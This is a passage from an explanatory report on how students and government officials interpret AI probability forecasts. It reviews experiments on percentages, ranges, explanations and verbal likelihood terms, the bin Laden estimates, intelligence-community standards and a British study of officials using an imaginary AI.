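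The last column of the table shows a weakness of percentages. When the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salt, students who saw the percentage were the most likely to decide against using it. An 18% chance apparently sounded too small to act on. Students who reported using a cutoff typically put it at about 30%. Only 2 of the 155 students who saw a probability in the first experiment mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

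An official could make the same mistake with the 7% forecast. She might take it as a reason to reject her $1 million plan, even though the plan breaks even at 5%. Once she has supplied the costs and benefits, an AI advisor can show the break-even point next to its forecast. None of these experiments tested that combination, but it seems promising because it lets her compare the two figures and leaves the value judgments to her.

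How much the students benefited from probabilities also depended on their early experience. Those who began with the less accurate forecasts gained no significant advantage from probabilities, even after the forecasts improved. If an AI advisor makes conspicuous mistakes in its first months, people may be reluctant to use its later, better numbers.

### Decisions made once

The salting game resembles an official's routine choices much more than her decision about air cleaners. The students made the same kind of choice 120 times and saw each result, whereas she will decide about air cleaners once and may not learn the outcome until 2040. A good student could win about $5 to $10, most participants in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments earned at most 25 cents for an accurate prediction, and nobody had to defend a choice to a legislative committee. Higher stakes might make people study a range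 more carefully, or might lead them to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Gaertig and Simmons also warn that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions.

Most of the ranges in these experiments also described quantities, such as the number of unemployed people or points in a game. The exception is Budescu's work, which used ranges of probabilities to define words. An official who receives "7%, with a range of 3% to 15%" has to understand uncertainty about a probability, which is harder, and people may not handle it as they handle a range of temperatures or scores.

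None of the experiments gave participants a model they could change and rerun, so they can't show whether seeing the model is more useful than seeing only the number. A fair test would need to give participants some information that the advisor lacks. Half of them could receive the 7% alone, and the other half could receive the calculation behind it, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.35. Everyone would then learn from a reliable source that the last factor should be 0.5. The correct forecast would become 10%, but only the second group could calculate it.

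## Experiments in which the advice came from an AI

Most experiments on AI advice use questions that have a right answer, such as logic puzzles. The AI gives its answer, sometimes with a probability that the answer is correct, and the participant accepts or overrides it. The colds forecast is different, because no single outcome can prove its 7% wrong. But known answers let researchers measure directly whether a format helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

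### Accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones

Suppose an AI is right on a share a of the questions. People accept a share g of its right answers, and they replace a share r of its wrong answers with the correct one. Their accuracy is then

a × g + (1 − a) × r.

A format that makes people more trusting tends to raise *g* and lower *r*, so it can change their behavior a lot without changing their accuracy. Someone who always follows the AI gets a score of *a*.

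Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both shares on two tasks. In one, 100 science and engineering students chose the picture that completes a grid of shapes. In the other, 80 students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each group had only 20 people, each person answered ten questions, and the researchers picked questions so that the AI was right on six of the ten. These are the main results:

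| Task | Added to the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law-school questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law-school questions | Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
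| Law-school questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the picture puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes as people who read explanations. But this comparison is only descriptive. Differences among the groups that had AI help were not significant for corrections (p = 0.055) or for acceptance (p = 0.21), and the groups were about equally accurate. With 20 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would usually detect a difference only if it was very large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while a specialized network called DCNet supplied the probabilities, so people may also have been reacting to different mistakes. Having any AI answer clearly helped, since students without one got only 24.6% right.

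People given explanations clearly did best on the law-school questions. The gap in accuracy between 72.5% and 47.0% was significant, and only the explanation group beat the 60% that people would have scored by always following the AI. The evidence that explanations helped people correct mistakes is less certain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error.

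Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the question, which is much harder with a description of shapes in a grid. The probabilities also differed in quality. On the picture puzzles the AI often spread its probability over several options, but on the law-school questions ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. A probability can help the reader spot a wrong answer only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. The reversal may therefore reflect how well each AI's probabilities tracked its errors more than any general difference between numbers and prose.

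People may also not make full use of helpful probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the picture puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% under a simple rule, which was to take the AI's answer if its top option was far enough ahead of the next and otherwise keep the participant's. The calculation was done afterwards on the same students' answers, so a new group might gain less. Still, an AI advisor could use the idea by marking the forecasts on which an official's own judgment is most likely to help.

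Overriding the AI becomes harder to justify as it improves. If the law-school group with explanations had kept the same habits with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have scored

0.9 × 89.2% + 0.1 × 47.5% ≈ 85%,

which is 5 points worse than following it blindly. Their habits would probably change with a better AI, but the arithmetic suggests that an official should override an accurate forecaster mainly when she has something specific that it lacks, such as her department's unpublished figures.

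### Why a fluent rationale can raise trust without raising accuracy

In a smaller experiment with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues found that explaining an AI's answer raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. Students first solved a picture puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

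A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

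None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive version raised reliance less, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Marusich and colleagues also found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs to be repeated, but the result would explain why following a fairly good AI more often didn't improve accuracy.

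The length of an explanation alone can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Participants saw the answer and its explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned internally. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

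The models' internal probabilities contained information about their reliability that their ordinary explanations left out, and the gap was large. Given one right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random, the internal probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the explanations could tell which was right 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

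Bayes' rule shows what an explanation would need to do. A convincing explanation should change a reader's odds that an answer is right as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(convincing explanation if right) / P(convincing explanation if wrong).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right 60% of the time and writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a reader's probability that the answer is right from 60% to only about 61%. If she feels 80% sure after reading it, she has treated good writing as strong evidence of a right answer. This is reasonable with people, because they often write badly about things they don't understand, but language models write fluently about almost anything.

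The same rule helps explain the law-school result. If readers can check an argument, fewer wrong answers will come with an explanation that convinces them. A rationale for the colds forecast is only partly checkable. The official can check whether fifty years of vaccine research failed, but she can't tell from the prose whether that failure justifies 7% or 15%. She also can't tell whether the rationale is faithful, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats as separate from whether it makes sense to readers and whether it helps them decide.

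Changing the wording can close some of the gap. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Yet their own answers were no more accurate. The questions were hard, and most participants had no relevant expertise. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that advice is weak is most useful to someone with another source to turn to, such as an official who can call a virologist after learning that the 40% for a new drug is mostly a guess.

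### Reading the evidence behind an answer

An official could also skip the explanation and read the sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score, and participants could open the two documents it had used. A third also read an explanation of the verdict, a third read why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest read no explanation. All participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

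People followed 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. Neither the presence of an explanation nor its type made a significant difference to how often they followed the AI. Participants didn't have to supply the right answer themselves, so rejecting a verdict was easier here than correcting an answer in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues.

Participants said they used the documents more than anything else on the screen, in 67.8% of decisions compared with 31.0% for the certainty score. Among participants who weren't shown an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those who were. Explanations therefore replaced some of the reading, although this didn't measurably harm decisions.

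People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and its evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are small, and they don't show whether reading the evidence made people skeptical or skepticism led them to read it. Skepticism came first for one participant, who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Overall, people with more trust also followed more of the AI's verdicts, but the paper reports the opposite for each of the three groups, so there may be a misprint.

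Convenience probably explains much of why participants read the documents. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28% of people clicked on an AI's links to its sources. In this study, the documents opened on the same screen, participants were paid, and each claim had only two documents. FutureSearch's colds forecast came with 212 sources, too many for an official to read. An AI advisor could show the two or three passages that most affected its probability next to the number.

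Some readers may still judge evidence by its appearance. Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An exposed model is made of numbers, so readers might give it the same undeserved credit.

The certainty score could easily mislead. For one claim, about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as was used to build it, the AI's verdict was "false, with 31% certainty". The score measured how evenly the model's internal scores were divided between the two verdicts. A reader might instead take it to mean a 31% chance that the claim is false, in which case the AI should have answered "true". An AI advisor that gives a percentage needs to state what it is a percentage of.

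### Ranges that explain an AI's prediction

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. Some received explanations of what would have changed the AI's prediction. For example, one might be that the predicted price would have passed a certain threshold if the house had between 120 and 140 square meters of floor space. This interval is a range of house sizes and doesn't measure the AI's uncertainty about the price, so the experiment did not test probability ranges, though the term "intervals" could suggest that it did.

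People with these interval explanations estimated prices more accurately than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Giving people a single alternative value, or a score for the importance of each feature, did not significantly improve their accuracy. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the experiment shows only that intervals work better than no explanation, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior to the other two.

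Participants later chose between their own estimate and the AI's. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI's more often than the control group did, but only when they could see all ten facts about the house. With three facts hidden, most people in every group chose the AI's estimate, and the explanations made no significant difference. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so relying on it was mostly sensible. The experiment doesn't show whether intervals would help people notice a bad prediction.

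Interval explanations come closest of these formats to exposing the model, because they show how a change in the inputs would change the output. But participants who saw them were no better than others at guessing what the AI would predict for new houses. If people don't learn how a model behaves from examples, an official may need to be able to rerun the calculation herself.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

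*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from November 2023 in which 991 people forecast real events with an AI assistant they could chat with. The six main questions asked for quantities at the end of that year, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and another had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that wouldn't give forecasts.

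People with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the biased assistant had 28% less. The difference between the two was not significant, although the biased assistant was much worse when the researchers asked it for forecasts directly. Its estimate of arrivals by sea was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

Much of the tie comes from one question, on the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

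Surprisingly, even the biased assistant helped. People may have ignored its less plausible numbers and used the conversation to learn, for instance, whether the answer was in the thousands or the millions. If so, the benefit might be smaller for probabilities, which everyone already knows lie between 0% and 100%. The experiment also had no group without an AI, so we can't tell from it whether biased advice is better than none. Neither assistant had internet access, whereas current forecasting systems do and can give an official new facts as well as a number.

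### Probability words from language models

If an official asks a chatbot for a summary, it may call an event "likely" or "unlikely" without giving the probability. In an article about his team's research, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), Mayank Kejriwal gives the example of a model that might use "likely" for an 80% probability when a human reader assumes about 65%. An official who read the word that way would reject a plan that breaks even at 70%, although the model's estimate supports it.

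Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that GPT-4 and 123 people assigned to 17 expressions of uncertainty. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of them, including "likely", where the medians were 15 percentage points apart. They agreed on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-4's median for "we doubt" shifted by 40 percentage points when the researchers prompted it in Chinese.

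Later models seem closer to human usage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave to 11 expressions with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. People disagree about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%.

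The probabilities that people and models assign to opposite words don't add up to 100% either. People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, and the models' add up to about 96%. So two officials could come away with different forecasts if one hears that infections are unlikely to halve and the other hears that they are likely not to halve.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. Most models gave roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance. Even a perfectly consistent model loses information this way, because 3% and 7% may both become "very unlikely". The two numbers lead to opposite decisions on the official's $1 million plan, which has a break-even point of 5%.

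Asking for a number avoids the translation, but models can also use numbers differently from people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with people on 210 everyday inferences, such as whether crops died after a drought. The models rarely gave probabilities near the middle of the scale, even where people did. When the researchers asked a model the same question 30 times, its answers almost always varied less than the answers of different people. These inferences have no correct probability, so the models weren't necessarily wrong. But if the official's staff ask an AI about colds ten times and get 7% or 8% each time, they shouldn't report "7% to 8%" as the range the evidence supports, because an AI can answer consistently and still be badly mistaken.

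### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compared the same forecast shown as a bare number, as a model with its workings visible, and as a range. Cohen and colleagues came close by comparing numbers with prose, but on the picture puzzles the AI changed along with the format. A cleaner test would use one set of AI forecasts and vary only the presentation. For the colds question, one group would see only the 7%, another would see the calculation behind it in a form they could change, a third would see the 7% with a range of 3% to 15%, and a fourth would see the 7% with a prose rationale.

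The questions would need known outcomes that participants couldn't look up, and some of the forecasts would need a deliberate error, such as a base rate from the wrong reference class. Participants could give their own probability before and after the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which students revised their forecasts after seeing numerical recommendations, and the final forecast counted for 75% of their score. Participants could then make a decision with a stated break-even point, to show whether better probabilities led to better choices.

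The most useful result would be how much further people moved towards sound forecasts than towards faulty ones. Giving a range would probably increase both movements a little, as confidence intervals did for Gaertig and Simmons. Showing people the model should reduce only their movement towards faulty forecasts, if they examine the factors and know enough to recognize a bad one. If the equation merely impresses them, they will rely more on both kinds of forecast, as they would with a fluent rationale. Researchers would need about 390 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two formats, whereas Cohen and colleagues had 20 in each group.

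## How officials handle probabilities, from humans and from AI

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public, who may not read a probability the way officials do. A few researchers have persuaded officials to take part.

### Percentages instead of words

National security agencies have long been wary of stating probabilities as percentages, partly for fear that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 officials at two American military colleges. Most were US officers around the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from agencies such as the State Department.

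The larger group, 208 people at the National War College, read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw the chances in words such as "likely", and others saw percentages. Everyone rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

Giving officials percentages instead of words didn't make them bolder. Average support was 0.10 points lower with percentages, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.49). Of the nine versions tested, three for each proposal, only the middle version of the hostage rescue showed a significant drop, of 0.92 points. One such result in nine could also be chance, but the other 199 officials saw only that version, and their support was lower with percentages too (4.52, compared with 5.33 with words), while their support for waiting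 was higher (4.11, compared with 3.14).

The percentages may have prompted more careful thought, but the two formats may also have conveyed different risks. In the verbal version, the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed if they were, and harm to civilians was "unlikely". The matching percentages were 65%, 80% and 35%. But in an older review that Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, people typically take these words to mean 69%, 85% and 16%. An official who read them that way would put the chance of a successful rescue at 59% (0.69 × 0.85) instead of 52% (0.65 × 0.80), and the chance of harm to civilians at 16% instead of 35%. She would then have good reason to support the raid more, even if the format had no effect on her caution.

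Under either explanation, an AI advisor should give the number. Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe how a vague phrase misled President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favorable.

Officials do less well when they have to produce the numbers themselves. The War College group also estimated probabilities for 35 questions, most of them about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave extreme answers more often. Their answers were 26 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 19 for the phrases. The accuracy gap depends on how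 the researchers converted phrases into numbers, and it shrank to 6% when they used the typical meanings from the older review. The more accurate half of the officials did not differ significantly in accuracy between the two formats.

An AI advisor spares officials this task unless they edit an exposed model. Someone who cuts the 40% for a new cold drug to 5% after one discouraging trial may be making this mistake. The mistake seems correctable. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

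### How far officials take in a range

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the others were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a program, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrollment from a baseline of 90%, and assigned probabilities to the possible effects. They then saw invented study results that were better or worse than they had expected, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none, and gave a new estimate.

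Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far they should have moved:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate),

where k = V(old) / [V(old) + V(study)]

and V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points and a study finds 4. If the study is exactly as uncertain as she is, k is 1/2 and she should move to 3. If its interval is twice as wide, its variance is four times as large, k falls to 1/5, and she should move only to 2.4.

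Participants seemed to adjust for the width of the interval less than Bayes' rule requires, but the result was significant in only one of the three main tests. There was stronger evidence that they updated more on good news than on bad. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both biases would affect a typical participant who read six new studies. She would expect a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 under Bayes' rule, and her 95% interval would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Policymakers were not significantly more biased than researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain despite knowing less about the programs.

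Another part of the experiment was more encouraging. In it, 308 participants divided money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the organizers would carry out one person's choice. When the evidence on cash payments had wide intervals, participants gave 8.4 percentage points less to the payments and 5.7 points more to research. They may not have updated their beliefs correctly, but they recognized that uncertain evidence is a reason to learn more. Manski fears that planners miss this when they receive only a point estimate.

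How a study reports its precision may also matter. In a follow-up with paid online participants instead of officials, people responded more sensibly to a study's sample size than to the equivalent confidence interval. They also offered more for results with a 99% interval than for the same results with a 95% interval, although the two contained the same information. An AI advisor could therefore give the number of past cases behind a base rate as well as a range around it. As in the earlier experiments, though, the intervals described quantities, not the probability of a single event.

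### The bin Laden estimates

In the spring of 2011, American intelligence agencies suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama asked his advisors how sure they were. According to accounts collected in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), the leader of the CIA team said 95%, most of the others said about 80%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. A few said 40% or 30%. Obama complained of getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

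Friedman and Zeckhauser think he should have averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the more credible ones. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. If one urn is 40% red marbles and the other is 80%, the chance of drawing red is 60%. With equal weights, estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average to 69%.

Equal weights were probably wrong here. The lowest figure came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would have discounted it. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. But the CIA team leader may have been too attached to his own case, and leaving out his 95% as well brings the average back to 70%. Obama's 50% was below all of these averages. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he leaned towards caution, or fell back on 50/50 as people often do when a question is complicated.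 They think his analysts should have done the weighing, since they knew the evidence and one another better than he did.

Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. In another of their examples, two analysts each start with a 5% probability that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%:

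| | Odds of an attack | Compared with the starting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Start (5%) | 0.053 | |
| Arms imports (30%) | 0.43 | 8.1 times higher |
| Air exercises (40%) | 0.67 | 12.7 times higher |
| Both | 0.053 × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4 | 103 times higher |

FutureSearch's 7% and Preseen's 8.8% are probably based on much the same public sources, so the health department official can reasonably average them to about 8%. Her department's unpublished figures on nasal sprays are new evidence, so she shouldn't average them in as if they were a third opinion.

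Friedman and Zeckhauser also claim that, for a choice among the options available now, a range is equivalent to its midpoint unless some values in it are more plausible than others. Defenders of ranges would object that having no idea which value is right is not a reason to weight them all equally. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, also disputes their account of Obama. He thinks the president's further comments make it clear that "50/50" was not a statement of odds. On that reading, Obama was only admitting that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that, a week after the raid, Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" on television but then explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Those remarks fit either interpretation.

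The dispute probably didn't affect the decision. Obama approved the raid when he thought the odds were roughly even, so he would presumably have approved it at 69% too. Bin Laden was in the compound, but one outcome can't show whether 60% or 95% was the better estimate.

### How much the number might change

Obama also had to decide whether to wait. More surveillance might have settled the question, but bin Laden might have noticed it and fled. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a confidence level of "low", "medium" or "high" doesn't help with this choice, because analysts can have low confidence in an estimate and still have no way to improve it. They suggest reporting an estimate's responsiveness instead, meaning how far it might shift within a given time as new information comes in.

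Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine three intelligence reports that all put the chance that bin Laden is at a suspected location at 70%. In the first, analysts have exhausted their sources, and their estimate in a month is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second, the estimate has a 75% chance of rising to 80%, a 20% chance of falling to 50% and a 5% chance of falling to zero. In the third, there is a 35% chance of proving within a month that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of proving that he isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The case for waiting is strongest in the third, because there is a 50% chance of settling the question within a month. In every report, the possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, average 70%. If the average were higher or lower, the analysts would expect their estimate to move in that direction and should already have changed it.

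An AI advisor with an exposed model can work out this kind of statement. Take the official's plan that costs $1 million and returns $20 million if infections halve. At 7%, its expected gain is $400,000. Suppose a drug trial will reveal whether a good enough product will exist. In the invented chain, there is a 40% chance that it will, which would raise the forecast to 17.5% and the plan's expected gain to $2.5 million. Otherwise the forecast falls to about zero and she keeps her money. If she waits, her expected gain is

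0.4 × $2.5 million = $1 million,

so waiting is worth $600,000, provided the plan would cost and return the same later. She couldn't have calculated this from the 7% alone, and a range of 3% to 15% wouldn't have told her either.

### What the intelligence agencies already require

American analysts have to state likelihood and confidence separately. The National Intelligence University traces the rules on confidence to the 9/11 attacks and to the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. That estimate used confidence language without explaining it. A 2004 law then required checks on whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty.

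The current rules are in Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the US intelligence agencies, and its director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive sets out seven bands, each of which also has an alternative term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
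| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence".

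These bands differ from the climate panel's, so a 92% chance is "very likely" in both systems, but an 85% chance is "very likely" only in this one. Ho and colleagues found that people understood the American and British intelligence scales of the time less well than scales based on how people ordinarily use the words. Any verbal scale also loses information. In this one, 7% and 15% are both "very unlikely". According to Friedman and colleagues, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 not to use percentages for likelihood. Under such a rule, an analyst who received the 7% from an AI would have to turn it back into words.

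The directive requires much more than a probability, though. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and name developments that would change their judgment. If an important assumption might be wrong, they should explain what would follow. An exposed model is well suited to showing this. The directive doesn't mention AI, but an analyst who puts an AI's forecast in a report still has to meet the directive's standards. A fluent rationale could appear to meet most of them without being faithful, so the analyst would also need to test whether it is faithful.

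Britain similarly separates likelihood from confidence. Analysts express likelihood in the standard terms of the Probability Yardstick and give a separate Analytical Confidence Rating. These rules also grew out of the Iraq war. A 2004 review by Lord Butler found that key British judgments hadn't reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them, and the government responded by creating a professional head of intelligence assessment to set common standards. One standard is that analysis must be auditable, which is hard to achieve when a forecast comes from a system whose workings nobody can follow.

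### Sixteen officials and an imaginary AI

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how senior officials treat AI advice. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for British ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from researchers working with the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a simulated election threat, using outputs from an imaginary AI system.

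The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources people could examine, such as public information or secret reports. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They thought its output could justify starting an investigation but was not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

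A minority of officials asked how the system had performed in the past and how its developers had trained it. They then dominated the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting AI-based intelligence in layers. The main report gives a judgment that a nontechnical reader can understand, and an annex on the system's performance and limitations is available on request. Before a major decision, officials could also attend a short expert briefing. This seems sensible, but the researchers proposed the format after the exercise and didn't test it. The officials who know least about AI may not know what to request, so someone on their staff should read the annex whether or not they ask.

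The study is less convincing on how to fill the top layer. Analysts would reduce a model's technical measures to accuracy and consistency over time, then merge these into one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would influence both the Yardstick term and the confidence statement. If doubts about the model make the stated likelihood more cautious and also lower the stated confidence, a reader may discount the forecast twice for the same doubts. A general rating also can't show that a system is good at elections and poor at new drugs, or which assumption in a forecast is weakest.

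Most participants thought the final report usually need only say that AI had played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for the judgment. That might be enough when an AI has sorted or translated documents. But when the AI has supplied the probability, the official needs to know that, or she may later ask the same system for a second opinion and take its agreement as confirmation.

Hughes and colleagues also propose accrediting AI systems on two levels. A central program would check that a system meets minimum standards of security, robustness and transparency, and that its developers have recorded its known biases. Each agency would then judge whether the system suits a particular problem. The agency's check matters more for forecasts, since a system can be secure and well documented but have no track record on the kind of question being asked. Approval would also have to be renewed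 periodically. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases. Developers of commercial forecasting systems also often replace the underlying language model.

Sixteen people in one exercise can't represent a government, and they may have acted more cautiously because researchers were watching. No comparison group saw the same warning from a human analyst, so the study can't measure how much of the participants' distrust was due to the AI. The imaginary system classified evidence rather than forecasting events. The report came out in April 2024, when AI forecasters were far less accurate than they are now. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. A better track record might speed up that change, but it wouldn't provide the corroboration that everyone in the exercise wanted.

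### What officials ask for

By June 2026, the accuracy of AI forecasters was no longer the main worry at a panel hosted by Harvard Kennedy School (2026). Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, said it was strange to work so hard on human judgment when AI might soon match or beat the best human forecasters. He said that experts rarely give probabilities in public debate partly because they want to protect their status. A prominent expert who gives a probability can at best tie with less prominent forecasters, and will more often lose standing by being wrong. Saying "a distinct possibility" is safer because it can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Experts' reluctance matters less now that a program can give a probability for almost any question in a few minutes.

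Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, thought researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about instead of from the academic literature. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, gave an example. In her field, she said, the disaster is going to happen, and officials succeed if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. Knowing the probability of a hurricane does little to help them reduce deaths. She needs to know how the death toll would change if she ordered an evacuation, which requires a forecast for each option. She also wants predictions to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what happens next.

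People who sell or study forecasts often complain that officials want reasons more than probabilities. FutureSearch's chief executive has said this about his own customers. He cites a paper in *Intelligence and National Security* which concluded that the most basic problem was decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates.

The experiments suggest that this view is too pessimistic. The officials at the War College supported a proposal more when its stated chances were better, so they were using the probabilities. Obama also asked for probabilities, and was frustrated because he received several with no explanation of why they differed. In the CETaS exercise, only a minority of the officials wanted to know how the AI worked, but all of them wanted evidence they could check without trusting the AI.

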